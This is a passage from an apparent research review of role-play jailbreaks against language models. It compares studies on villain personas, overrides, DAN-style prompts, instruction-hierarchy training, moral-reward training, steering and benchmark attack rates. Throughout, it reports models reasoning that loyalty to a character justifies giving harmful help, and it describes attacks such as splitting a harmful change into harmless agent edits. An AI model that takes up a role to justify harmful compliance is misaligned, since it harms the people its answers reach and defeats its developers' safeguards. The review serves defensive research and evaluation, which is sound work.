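- moral justification, or presenting the harm as serving a higher purpose
- using euphemisms for the harm
- comparing the act with something worse
- shifting responsibility to an authority
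- spreading responsibility across a group
- disregarding the consequences
- dehumanising the victims
- blaming the victims

The researchers adapted these categories to role-play, and moral justification changed most. In MD-Trace, it means reasoning that the model must comply to stay faithful to its character. "Loyalty to the role" would be a more accurate name, because little about this reasoning is moral. Disregarding the consequences means reasoning that the harm doesn't matter because the scene is fictional.

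The table shows the results for the four models with visible reasoning when they played villains in the rewritten scenes.

| Model | Complied | Noted the risk | Justified compliance by the role | Dismissed the harm as fictional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 83.8% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 86.0% | 66.0% | 92.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.5% | 54.1% | 93.9% | 3.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.0% | 92.9% | 17.2% | 1.0% |

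The reasoning was usually based on what the character would do. As the last column shows, it was rarely based on the idea that the harm is unreal because it is only a story, which counts against a common explanation of role-play jailbreaks.

GPT-4o-mini judged the reasoning. In a sample of 200 responses, two of the researchers agreed with its classification of justifications 97 percent of the time. But the judge's published instructions describe only three of the eight categories, which may partly explain why it found almost no examples of the other five.

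Qin and colleagues claim that in 92 percent of successful villain jailbreaks, the reasoning identified the harm and then justified compliance. Their results rule this out for the three models that usually complied. Qwen3-32B noted the risk in 66.0 percent of all villain cases and complied in 86.0 percent. Even if it complied every time it noted the risk, those cases would make up at most 77 percent of its successful jailbreaks. The same calculation gives a maximum of 76 percent for DeepSeek and 74 percent for Qwen3-8B. The 92 percent figure matches the average rate at which these models justified compliance, whether or not they mentioned the risk.

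Models still often recognised the harm and complied. The same results imply that they noted the risk in at least 60 percent of successful jailbreaks for Qwen3-32B, 57 percent for DeepSeek and 38 percent for Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with the persona selection account. Villains in fiction often know that a plan will hurt people and carry it out anyway, so a model that continues a villain's part does not need to treat the plan as harmless.

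### Whether the reasoning shows the cause

A model's written reasoning could help produce its answer, or it could be a plausible story that accompanies a decision made elsewhere in the model. Qin and colleagues tried to tell which by hiding the final answers and asking a judge to predict from the reasoning alone whether the model would comply. The judge was right 93.5 percent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the reasoning contains information relevant to the decision and is more than an explanation after the fact.

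The test shows that the reasoning and the answer agree, but not that one causes the other. Reasoning often ends with a plan for the answer, so a judge that reads the plan can easily predict the answer. The prediction would be just as accurate if the model's activations had already determined the answer before the model wrote any reasoning.

The justification is also a poor predictor of whether the model complies. Qwen3-8B justified compliance by the role in 93.9 percent of villain cases but complied in only 73.5 percent. At least 20 percent of villain cases therefore included the justification but not compliance, and these made up more than three-quarters of the cases in which the model did not comply. The justification cannot produce compliance by itself, although it might be one of several things that compliance requires.

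Qin and colleagues report that their classification of justifications predicts compliance better than a simple label for whether the model stays in character, with an AUROC of 0.842 against 0.724 on Qwen3-32B. AUROC measures only how well each one predicts compliance, and the result covers one model.

Models also fail this way without writing out a justification. Llama-3.1-70B, which writes no separate reasoning, complied with 35.4 percent of tasks as a flawed but good character and 76.1 percent as an egoist. For Qwen3-32B, which does write out its reasoning, compliance rose from 27.0 to 83.7 percent between the same two groups. Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on model internals also used models that answered without reasoning first, and role-play reversed most of their refusals. A model without visible reasoning might still justify its compliance internally, but there would be no written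 record of it.

A more direct test would be to delete the appeal to the character from the model's reasoning, leave the recognition of harm in place, and let the model continue. If compliance fell more than it did after deleting an unrelated sentence, the appeal would be contributing to the decision. Qin and colleagues trained a model to reject such appeals in a defence called MD-Shield, but the training examples also ended in refusals, so the model could have learned to refuse without its rejection of the appeal affecting the decision.

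## Why training that stops commands leaves characters effective

In Singh's larger experiment, moral-reward training removed nearly all of the override's effect on Gemma-2-27B but less than half of the effect of playing Lord Varys. The contrast was sharper on the smaller Gemma-2-9B, where rewarding moral reasoning cut the degradation from the override from 0.197 to 0.018, while the degradation from fiction rose slightly, from 0.196 to 0.221.

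One hypothesis is that the two prompts differ in who makes the decision. An override is addressed to the assistant and has to mention the rules it cancels, which gives training a clear target. A role-play prompt puts another character in the assistant's place and doesn't have to mention any rules. A model may have learned that the assistant is fair without learning the same about a character such as Varys.

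The simplest form of this hypothesis can't be right. An unnamed schemer also replaces the assistant, yet in the 30-scenario run the reasoning-trained model resisted that generic role about as well as it resisted the override, although its training had included neither. The hypothesis therefore applies at most to roles the model doesn't easily drop, which might include famous characters.

The hypothesis also concerns more than one kind of training, but Singh's evidence is only about rewards. Developers can reward a model for acting well, or they can teach it which instruction to follow when two conflict.

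### Training models to rank instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced a way to train models to rank instructions by their source. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples. In some, the lower-ranked instruction was compatible with the higher-ranked one, as when a user asks a car-sales assistant to speak Spanish, and the model learned to follow both. In others, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as though the lower-ranked one were absent, or to refuse if it could not proceed.

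This training suits overrides, which conflict with higher-ranked instructions almost by definition. A jailbreak often conflicts with no earlier instruction, because it targets behaviour that comes from safety training. Wallace and colleagues recognised this difference, left jailbreaks out of the training data and used them only as a test. The model's resistance to them still improved by more than 30 percent.

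It is hard to tell how much of that improvement applies to role-play. The test prompts came from a jailbreak-sharing website and from a set already known to work on ChatGPT, and the results do not separate role-play from other techniques. The researchers also placed the prompts in the system message, where a model that only obeyed the ranking would have followed them. The model must therefore have learned something besides the ranking, possibly a general tendency to refuse text that resembles an attack. It also refused more harmless requests when they came inside jailbreak-style prompts, which fits that explanation. Role prompts were also not entirely new to the model, because in one kind of training example a user told it that it was now DAN.

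Ranking instructions can make a role more stable. In one test, the system message casts the model as a talkative monkey who discusses only sport climbing, and the user tells the model that it has a new job guarding an important system. The ordinary model accepted the new job and said the phrase the attacker wanted. The model with hierarchy training replied that it just wanted to talk about climbing. This is the right result for the developer of a climbing chatbot, but the training protects whichever role has the highest rank. Singh put the Varys prompt in the system message, so a model that followed this ranking perfectly would go on playing Varys unless a rule ranked above the system message stopped it.

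The same group's successor work makes it easier to see why a role can get past such training. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, start with the set B₀ of all possible responses and work down the ranking. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at level i, the responses still allowed after that level are:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets

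Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose a system message forbids the model to reveal a PIN. If the user orders the model to reveal it, no response can satisfy both messages, and the model should ignore the user. If the user instead asks for a reply from Long John Silver, the model can satisfy both messages by playing Silver without mentioning the PIN, so the rule requires it to do that. Only a test can show whether the model actually keeps the secret while playing the role. If no higher-ranked message contains a moral rule, the role does not conflict with any of them.

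Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple rules of this sort, such as writing only valid JSON or never giving out a phone number. An attacker model wrote messages that conflicted with the rules and revised them after seeing which ones worked. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models by hand, and these attacks succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks before the training and 11.7 percent after it.

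However, the researchers excluded jailbreaks from training because a short computer program had to grade every task, and no such program can judge jailbreaks reliably. One of the tests is called "impersonation", but it consists of a fake system message, similar to Singh's override. Some of the paid attackers may well have tried characters, but the published results don't break down their methods.

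One result suggests that hierarchy training might help against characters when the system message contains a written safety policy. With such a policy, the training reduced unsafe behaviour from 6.6 to 0.7 percent, and the model remained about as helpful. A harmful request conflicts with the written policy whichever character the model is playing. However, the researchers did not test whether the reduction holds when the model is playing a character.

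In the newest work in this line, *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026), Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues divide a task into goals, which specify what to accomplish, and constraints, which limit how. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and Nvidia contained conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals. So they generated 9,544 examples in which each message is an instruction to process the other. For example, the system message might say to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message says to swap the uppercase and lowercase letters in the system message. The correct response puts the user's message inside the tags without acting on it.

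The benefits of training on these odd exercises carried over to realistic tasks. Chen and colleagues measured performance under conflict as a share of performance on the same task without conflict. The training raised this measure by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B on four benchmarks, which cover rule following, competing tasks, access controls and instructions hidden in tool results. None of these categories isolates fictional roles, and the researchers did not test the trained models against attackers who adapt to them.

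A model trained this way learns to treat the lower-ranked message as material to work on. This would protect a translation service, since a prompt about Varys would just be more text to translate. It helps less in open conversation, where the model is supposed to act on the user's message and a request for a character is often legitimate.

*IH-Benchmark* (2026), which supplied one of the four benchmarks, draws a similar boundary, counting a jailbreak as a failure of the hierarchy when the resulting behaviour conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Models learn the ranks from labels in their input. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's published rules set five fixed levels of authority, and special labels mark which level applies to the text. These labels identify the source of a message but not which character should answer.

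None of this work compares a character with an override before and after hierarchy training, so it does not show that characters get through. The argument that they would depends on how a conflict is defined, but both OpenAI studies found improvements in areas their training had left out.

### Rewards for moral actions and moral reasoning

Singh's training never asks the model to rank instructions. The model plays the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and its total reward takes one of these forms:

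reward for moral actions: R = game payoff + 0.5 × action reward

reward for moral reasoning: R = game payoff + 0.5 × reasoning reward

For the reasoning reward, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded how good the reasoning was, whether it kept to duty-based principles, and whether it supported the action the model chose. It also deducted points for what Singh calls gamification.

The attack prompts that Singh added to the training might have produced the resistance by themselves, so Singh trained other copies with a random reward between 0 and 4, the range of Claude's grades. One copy was trained with the attack prompts and another without them. The table gives the average degradation across all five attacks on the 205 scenarios.

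| Reward | Attack prompts in training | Mean degradation |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No | 0.175 |
| Random | No | 0.177 |
| Random | Yes | 0.168 |
| Moral actions | Yes | 0.045 |
| Moral reasoning | Yes | 0.030 |

Exposure to the attacks was not enough. A permutation test comparing random and reasoning rewards, both with attack prompts, gave p = 0.003. The test shuffles the scores between the two models to see how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

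Fiction accounted for about a quarter of the total degradation before training on moral reasoning and about four-fifths of what remained afterward.

Singh concludes that the reasoning reward needs some moral structure, but the controls support only the weaker claim that the reward has to depend on what the model writes. Claude graded the reasoning for quality and consistency as well as morality, so the model might have benefited from practice at reasoning carefully before it acts. Singh did not run a control that rewarded clear but non-moral reasoning about the game, which would help to separate these explanations. Singh acknowledges that some of the reasoning reward's advantage over the action reward may come from copying Claude's judgement. Nobody checked Claude's grades against human moral judgements.

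Random rewards are also a weak control for change in general, because they favour no particular behaviour and so their effects tend to cancel out. Singh measured how similar the trained models' activations were to the untrained model's, on a scale where 1 means essentially the same arrangement. The model with random rewards and attack prompts averaged 0.98, so it had hardly changed, while the moral reasoning and moral actions models averaged 0.82 and 0.83. The comparison therefore cannot rule out that other training would also have made the model resist these attacks if it had changed the model as much as the moral training did.

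The result for moral actions is harder to explain. Gemma cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before training, which left the action reward little to correct. The reward was positive in only 10 of 3,040 recorded attempts, yet mean degradation fell by about three-quarters. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still push training in a consistent direction. The game's payoffs are an unlikely cause. In the 30-scenario run, payoffs alone reduced mean degradation only from 0.162 to 0.153, while adding the action reward brought it down to 0.032. But Singh did not combine payoffs alone with attack prompts, or try an equally rare reward unrelated to morality. Singh accepts that the second omission leaves the cause open, and makes the strong claim only for moral reasoning.

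It is unclear how many trained models these averages cover. Singh describes the five random seeds as separate training runs. But the untrained model's scores also varied across five seeds, by about as much as the trained models' did, and Singh's list of models for release seems to include only one for each kind of training. If Singh trained each version once and tested it five times, the small difference between 0.045 and 0.030 could be due to chance in training. The much larger difference from random rewards would be harder to explain that way.

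### Steering at layer 21

Singh then tried to reproduce the benefit of training by editing the untrained model's activations. For each of the 1,025 attacked prompts, Singh recorded the activations of the reasoning-trained and untrained models at layer 21 of 46. The average difference between them gave a direction, which Singh added to the untrained model's activations as it ran.

At the best strength, steering reduced mean degradation from 0.173 to 0.054. The trained model's figure was 0.030, so steering achieved 83 percent of the possible improvement. Singh reports that steering recovered only 29 percent on fiction and about 94 percent on the other attacks, and presents fiction as the case that steering cannot handle.

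The 83 percent and the 29 percent have different denominators. The 29 percent is the fall in the raw fiction score, from 0.280 to 0.198, as a share of 0.280, and does not involve the trained model. The next table puts every attack on the same scale as the 83 percent. Singh does not report these percentages, which are calculated from the scores in Singh's tables by subtracting each model's score without an attack and dividing the improvement from steering by the improvement from training.

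| Attack | Degradation, untrained | With steering | With training | Share of training's benefit recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 0.220 | 0.139 | 0.122 | 83% |
| Override | 0.197 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 98% |
| Pragmatic | 0.190 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 69% |
| Authority | 0.174 | 0.038 | about 0.006 | about 81% |
| Dilemma | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 89% |

Fiction does not stand out on this scale. Steering recovered about as much of training's benefit against fiction as it did on average, and more than it did against the pragmatic attack. For the other four attacks together, it recovered about 84 percent, which is also lower than the 94 percent Singh gives.

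Fiction still has the largest remaining effect, at 0.139 with steering and 0.122 with training. Steering left so much of it because training did too. Steering along a single direction reproduced most of what training achieved, including its weakness against Varys, so the steering results give no reason to think that resisting fiction depends on a more complicated mechanism than resisting the other attacks.

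Even the 83 percent may be too high, because Singh calculated the direction from the same attacked prompts later used to test it, and chose the layer and strength after seeing results. Several checks do support the result. At half the best strength, the same procedure did nothing useful at layers 12, 18, 24 and 36. A direction that separated attacked from unattacked prompts within the trained model had no effect. Steering also reduced accuracy on ETHICS less than training did, from 78.0 to 74.5 percent rather than to about 68 percent. At four times the best strength, however, the model gave unreadable answers to 140 of 205 scenarios.

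Another of Singh's measurements is better evidence that fiction differs from the other attacks. Singh tested how well a direction separates attacked from unattacked prompts when it is calculated without the attack being tested. The separation, measured as Cohen's d (the distance between two averages in units of the typical spread around them), was 4.6 for fiction and between 7.5 and 9.7 for the other attacks. Singh says the direction "fails" on fiction, which is too strong, since two groups 4.6 units apart would barely overlap. Fiction seems to share much of its internal signature with the other attacks, but less than they share with one another. This could reflect a change of character or any other difference between the prompts.

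### Removing attention heads one at a time

To explain the remaining effect of fiction, Singh looked for attention heads that help or hinder the trained model while it plays Varys. Singh switched off each of the 160 heads in five layers, one at a time, and measured the change in the agentic ethical score on 30 scenarios, counting any change above 0.02.

Removing any one of 25 heads, which Singh calls "alignment heads", made the model's choices worse, while removing any one of 38 "compliance heads" made them better. Removing one compliance head lowered the score from 0.189 to 0.120, the largest improvement. Singh proposes that moral conduct under attack depends on the balance between the two groups. Most of the strongest compliance heads were in layers 12 and 21, while the strongest alignment head was in layer 36, the last one tested. Singh suggests that the model first takes up the role and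 then applies what it learned in training.

The threshold of 0.02 is very low for an average over only 30 scenarios. It equals a change of 0.6 in the total, which a different choice in a single scenario could produce. Many of the 63 heads may have qualified for that reason. The largest effects are more credible because they require different choices in at least three scenarios. The excess of compliance heads is weak evidence too. Every comparison uses the same starting score of 0.189, so if that score happened to be high, removing almost any head would appear to help.

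Singh ran the test only under fiction. A head that worsens the model's choices when it plays Varys might also do so under an override or with no attack, and then it would not explain why characters are effective. Singh also did not compare the chosen heads with random ones, as the Llama head experiment did when it traced the effect of a fictional scenario on harmful compliance. Nor did Singh switch off several compliance heads together to see whether the Varys role became less effective. A useful next step would be to repeat the test with the override and with no attack, and then remove the heads that matter only for fiction and test the model on scenarios that were not used to choose them.

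### Suppressing a persona as well as restoring refusal

If a role does more than weaken refusal, strengthening refusal should leave some of the role's effect in place, and suppressing the persona should remove more of it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested both on Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state that it updates with each token.

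Bosco and Srinivasan calculated a refusal direction from the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. A simple classifier then checked each new prompt, and if it flagged the prompt as harmful, the software added the refusal direction throughout the answer. They tested 200 harmful requests with each kind of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Attack success, no defence | With refusal amplified |
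|---|---|---|
| Prompt that dictates how the answer begins | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Persona role-play | 81.5% | 30.0% |

Of the three, persona role-play was the least successful without a defence and the most successful with one. When Bosco and Srinivasan also suppressed the persona, its success rate fell further, to 17.5 percent. This is consistent with the persona contributing something that a stronger refusal signal does not cancel. It also adds to the finding that role-play weakens the signal of harm at the start of the answer, since restoring refusal there might not affect the persona.

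The persona in this test was DAN, though, so part of what the researchers suppressed may have been a response to an order to ignore the rules. The test also measured harmful content, whereas Singh measured moral choices. Even so, the lower figure for fictional framing suggests that a story was easier to counter than a persona on this model.

The result depends heavily on the model. On Mistral-7B, amplifying refusal alone did not reduce the success of persona role-play. The combined method failed in different ways on RWKV-6, which also works without attention, and Zamba2, which mixes the two designs. Bosco and Srinivasan describe the method as a fix for one kind of attack and say it needs separate calibration for every model.

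## Which models and settings are susceptible

Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, looks fairly resistant to role-play in one experiment and highly susceptible in another. In Singh's moral scenarios, the Varys prompt worsened its choices only about a third as much as it worsened Gemma-2-27B's. When Chowdhury and colleagues placed professional roles around harmful requests, it refused at most about a tenth of them on average. In the small test of famous characters, the Mistral models were unusually susceptible, while Llama and four other models gave little harmful help. Susceptibility depends on the role, the request and the outcome measured, so comparing conditions one at a time makes more sense than ranking models overall.

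### Model size and moral choices

Singh repeated the 30-scenario run on Gemma-2-9B, a smaller model from the same family as Gemma-2-27B, and on Llama-3.1-8B. The table, calculated from Singh's scores, gives the degradation caused by the Varys prompt and by the override, before and after training with the reward for moral reasoning.

| Model | Fiction, before | Fiction, after | Override, before | Override, after |
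|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.217 | 0.093 | 0.153 | 0.021 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.196 | 0.221 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.069 | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.019 |

The two Gemma models were about equally susceptible to fiction before training, although one is three times the size of the other, and they differed only after training. The trained Gemma-2-9B resisted the other four attacks almost completely, with scores within 0.04 of its score without an attack. Fiction was still at least as damaging as before training, and training with the reward for moral actions did not help either (a score of 0.264, against 0.246 with no training).

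The gap between the two trained models is probably too large for the choice of scenarios to explain. But Singh did not repeat the larger 205-scenario experiment on the smaller model, and two models are too few to show that model size matters.

Singh offers a reason why rewards for moral reasoning might work better on larger models. In earlier work on a 2B Gemma model, the judge gave nearly every answer the same grade, so the model had little to learn from. The grades varied more for the 9B model and slightly more still for the 27B model. But this difference in grades cannot explain the result for fiction, because Gemma-2-9B learned to resist the override from the same grades, and fiction remained just as effective after training with the reward for moral actions, which didn't use the judge.

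Llama's results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Training reduced the override's effect by about two-thirds but did not reduce fiction's. However, when Llama was trained with a reward for moral actions, the override remained slightly more damaging than fiction (0.074 against 0.065), so the contrast between fictional characters and direct commands did not appear in every version of the model.

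It is also unclear how much of Llama's response is real rather than chance. Singh writes that no individual attack on Llama had a significant effect, but the study's appendix marks six of the 20 tests as significant at the 5 percent level, including the fiction tests on all three trained versions. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 independent tests. These tests share scenarios and were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so the six results are suggestive but not conclusive.

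Singh suggests that Llama 3.1 may have resisted the system message telling it to play Varys because it has a stronger tendency to follow instructions. That explanation is odd, since a model that follows instructions more closely should play him more faithfully.

The yes-or-no ETHICS questions give clearer evidence for the untrained Gemma-2-9B. Its accuracy fell from 81.0 to 67.5 percent under fiction but only to 80.5 percent under the override, a pattern similar to the larger Gemma's. The trained versions gave unreadable answers to most questions under several attacks, so their results are not useful. Llama got only 62.5 percent right without any attack and did little better than guessing on one of the two sets of questions, which left little room for a character to lower its accuracy.

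A model might also be susceptible because it plays the same character erratically, choosing well on one run and badly on the next. Singh's repeated runs suggest that this was a minor factor for Gemma-2-27B. Across five runs of the 205 scenarios, the untrained model's average score had a standard deviation of 0.007 as Varys and 0.008 as Cersei, much smaller than the 0.042 gap between the two characters. However, averaging over 205 scenarios could hide erratic choices in individual ones.

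### Model size and harmful requests

Chowdhury and colleagues tested one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, on 520 requests from AdvBench. They used only the prompt in which the model joins a team that tests defences by imitating attackers. Harmful compliance rose from 2.5 percent without the role to 34.2 percent with it, and refusal fell from 95.0 to 64.8 percent.

The smaller models in the study did worse, each refusing at most 10.4 percent of requests on average across the four role-play prompts. Even if all of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals had come under the prompt used on the 70B model, it could have refused only about 42 percent of those requests. The larger Llama was therefore more resistant, but it still gave harmful help with about a third of the requests.

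The harmful-benign contrast in its activations weakened, as it did in the smaller models. When role-play turned a refusal into harmful compliance, the contrast fell from 0.74 at the request to 0.07 at the start of the answer. When the model still refused, the contrast at the start of the answer was 0.17.

The smaller models are also susceptible to automatically generated role-play prompts, not only to the four that Chowdhury and colleagues wrote by hand. The team generated prompts in the style of an earlier attack method called GUARD and tried three for each of 50 requests. At least one of the three turned a refusal into harmful compliance for 62 percent of requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 58 percent on Gemma-2-9B and 46 percent on Qwen2.5-7B. These rates allow three attempts per request, so they are not comparable with the single-attempt rates above.

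The MLCommons benchmark covers more models under one protocol. Maple and colleagues split their eight open-weight models into three with fewer than 31 billion parameters (Gemma 3N E4B, LFM2-24B and Qwen 2.5 7B) and five with 31 billion or more (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M2.7). Across all kinds of attack, unsafe responses rose on average from 11.1 to 18.7 percent.

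Nearly all of that increase came from the smaller systems, whose unsafe responses rose by about 21 points on average. Since the overall average increase was 7.6 points, the average change for the five larger systems must have been close to zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests, and the increase for GPT-OSS 120B was only 3.3 points.

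These figures combine eleven attacks, and the benchmark does not break down each system's results by category of attack, so it doesn't show directly whether the larger systems resisted role-play. The average for role-play and templates, 35.7 percent, suggests that some did not. If all five larger systems had responded safely every time, the three smaller ones would have had to give unsafe responses to about 95 percent of these prompts.

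The category is also broader than role-play. A template is a ready-made text with a space for the harmful request, and it need not contain a character or a story. Because the benchmark keeps its attacks secret, readers can't tell how much of the 35.7 percent comes from role-play. The benchmark also can't separate the effect of a famous character from that of an unnamed one.

Maple and colleagues call the difference between small and large models preliminary, and the test gives further reasons for caution. Gemma 4 31B sits almost exactly on the dividing line, and if it had counted as small, that group's average increase would have been below 16 points. Qwen 2.5 7B was one of the three models the team used to choose the most effective version of each attack, and a related Qwen model helped generate one of the attacks. The prompts may therefore have suited Qwen better than the other models.

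It is also unclear why some large systems became safer under attack. They may have detected the jailbreaks or failed to decode the more heavily disguised requests, or the judge may have failed to interpret their answers. Failure to decode the request is unlikely to explain resistance to role-play, which is normally in plain language. In Wilson's small test of commercial models, by contrast, Claude Haiku scored better on fictional framing than the larger Claude Opus.

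### Written reasoning

Qwen3-14B can answer directly or write out its reasoning first, so Chowdhury and colleagues compared the two modes on the same requests. The table shows the rates of harmful compliance. Where a role was present, the rate is an average over the four role-play prompts.

| Requests | Reasoning | Plain request | With role-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Off | 0.0% | 97.4% |
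| AdvBench | On | 0.4% | 91.1% |
| HarmBench | Off | 25.0% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | On | 29.5% | 87.9% |

Reasoning lowered harmful compliance under role-play by 6.3 points on AdvBench and made almost no difference on HarmBench, so it clearly did not protect this model. It is less clear whether reasoning helped slightly, because the two modes had different length limits. In the reasoning mode, the reasoning and the answer shared a limit of 1,536 tokens, so some answers could have been cut off before they became harmful.

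As in the main experiment, only the plain requests came with a system message, but that was true in both modes.

Chowdhury and colleagues found the weakened harmful-benign contrast with reasoning both on and off. When reasoning was on, they measured the contrast before the reasoning began, so the result does not show whether it recovered as the model wrote.

Other reasoning models respond very differently. In the villain scenes by Qin and colleagues, Qwen3-32B usually complied and GPT-OSS-20B rarely did, although both wrote out their reasoning. OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS model was also among the more resistant systems in the MLCommons benchmark. How a developer trains a model to use its reasoning probably matters more than whether the model reasons at all. But the models differ in more than their training, so these comparisons cannot isolate the cause.

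### Newer releases and fixed templates

Most of the experiments above used open models that are weaker than the leading commercial ones. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three recent Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which built HackAgent, the tool used for the attacks.

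The test used 7,826 harmful requests. Franco counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different developer, rated the response harmful. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search through many rewritten prompts | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting in response to refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | Not run |
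| A single persuasive rewording | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

The figures for repeated rewriting cover only some of the requests, and fewer for Fable 5 than for Opus 4.8.

None of the rows covers role-play alone. The persuasive rewordings mix role-play with appeals to authority and hypothetical questions. The fixed templates include DAN-style role-play, but also encodings, ciphers, split requests, sets of examples and a request for an encyclopedia article.

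Franco tried six templates on every request, so each had 7,826 attempts. All six together produced 80 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8 and 17 against Fable 5. Even if all of these came from the DAN-style template, its success rate would be only 1.0 percent against Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent against Fable 5. The best DAN-style prompts succeeded almost every time on GPT-3.5 in 2023, so these two models are far more resistant to them.

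That result applies to a fixed text that anyone can recognise and train against. Franco's results for persuasion suggest that a role written to suit a particular request may work better. Franco describes Fable 5.1 as especially weak against plausible professional or creative reasons for a request, such as writing a violent scene for a novel. This is Franco's interpretation of the pattern across topics, not a measured rate for novelists or any other role.

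Newer models were not always safer. Fable 5.1 was the newest of the three, yet a single persuasive rewording succeeded about 18 times as often against it as against Fable 5. Some of the difference could come from how often each model responded. Across the search and persuasion attacks, Fable 5 did not respond to 44 percent of prompts, compared with 24 percent for Fable 5.1. When Franco counted only prompts that received a response, persuasion still succeeded 9.5 percent of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.7 percent against Fable 5. For the search attacks, the same adjustment narrowed the gap to 12.1 percent for Fable 5.1 and 9.7 percent for Fable 5.

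The comparison between the Fable models has a more serious weakness. Franco used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1 than for the other two models, so better attacks may explain part of the increase. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved every kind of attack about equally, and says the gap under search disappears entirely once unanswered prompts are excluded, but Franco's table still shows a gap of 2.3 points. The very large difference under persuasion is harder to attribute to the attacker alone, although its exact size is uncertain.

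The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many of the five judges must call a response harmful. Fable 5.1 did worse when at least three had to, and Opus 4.8 did worse when only one or two had to. Fable 5 did best under every rule.

### The subject of the request

A role that fails on one topic may succeed on another. In the MLCommons benchmark, unsafe responses increased most under attack on the topics that models handled most safely when asked plainly. The rate rose from 1.6 to 16.7 percent for violent crime and from 3.7 to 17.9 percent for weapons capable of mass harm. For sexual content, it started much higher, at 20.3 percent, and fell to 17.7 percent. Maple and colleagues point out that the safest topics had the most refusals for an attack to overcome.

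The weak topics also differ between models. Franco combined the search and persuasion attacks and found that Opus 4.8 was weakest on phishing and ransomware, where 26.7 percent of attempts succeeded. Both Fable models were at or near zero on that topic. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, at 45.6 percent, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7 percent. Under the search attacks alone, the rate of harmful answers to requests involving child safety was 10.2 percent for Fable 5 and 5.5 percent for Fable 5.1.

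These figures again combine role-play with other attacks, but they are still a reason not to judge a model from a role-play test on a single topic. A model that keeps refusing requests for malware may be much less reliable when asked for advice on manipulating someone.

### Placement, long conversations and agents

Where the role appears in the prompt may matter as much as the model. Wei and colleagues found that placement had a large effect on GPT-4 in 2023. Neither Singh nor Chowdhury and colleagues moved the same role from the system message to the user message, so the effect on newer models is uncertain.

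Singh also argues that an attacker could insert a role through a retrieved document or the output of a software tool. This is plausible for applications that read external text, but Singh did not test personas placed there. A model that treats such text as untrusted might ignore the role.

Long conversations are also untested by Singh's scenarios and the MLCommons benchmark, which each involved only a single exchange. A user who builds up a character over an hour might have more influence than either test suggests. The conversation in which GPT-4.1, playing Voldemort, refused early on and later gave harmful advice is consistent with that. But it was only one conversation, and the questions changed along the way, so its length may not explain why the model's responses changed.

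There is even less evidence about agents, which are models that run commands, edit files and use other software. In some 2026 agent tests, story framing did not show an advantage. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared several attack methods on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running three models. One method, ReNeLLM, rewrites a request and nests it inside another task. Chowdhury and colleagues group it with attacks based on personas and fictional scenarios.

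In all three sets of tasks, ReNeLLM had the lowest average success rate of the methods compared. It succeeded 0.6 percent of the time in the set where attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads while working. It also did worse on average than the attacks published with the benchmarks, which involved no search for better prompts.

This is weak evidence about fiction, because nesting a request need not involve a story and the comparison changed much more than the framing. But it does suggest that a method designed for chatbots may not transfer to agents. Some attacks on agents also don't need a character. In one example from Mao and colleagues, an attacker asks for six routine file edits that are each harmless but together remove a security check. A role could make an agent more willing to take an obviously harmful action, but it adds little when no single action looks harmful.

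### The conditions compared

The confidence ratings in the table are judgements of how well the evidence supports each statement, based on the number of models tested, the quality of the comparison and whether the test isolated role-play.

| Condition | Evidence | Outcome measured | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from different developers differ greatly | Mistral's models became much more harmful with famous personas, while five others mostly did not | Harmful content | Fairly high |
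| Larger models resist role-play better | Chowdhury and colleagues found more refusals in Llama-3.1-70B than in the 8B version; Wilson's results for Claude point the other way | Harmful content | Low |
| Moral-reward training protects larger models better against characters | Singh's training weakened fiction on Gemma-2-27B but not on Gemma-2-9B | Moral choices | Low to moderate |
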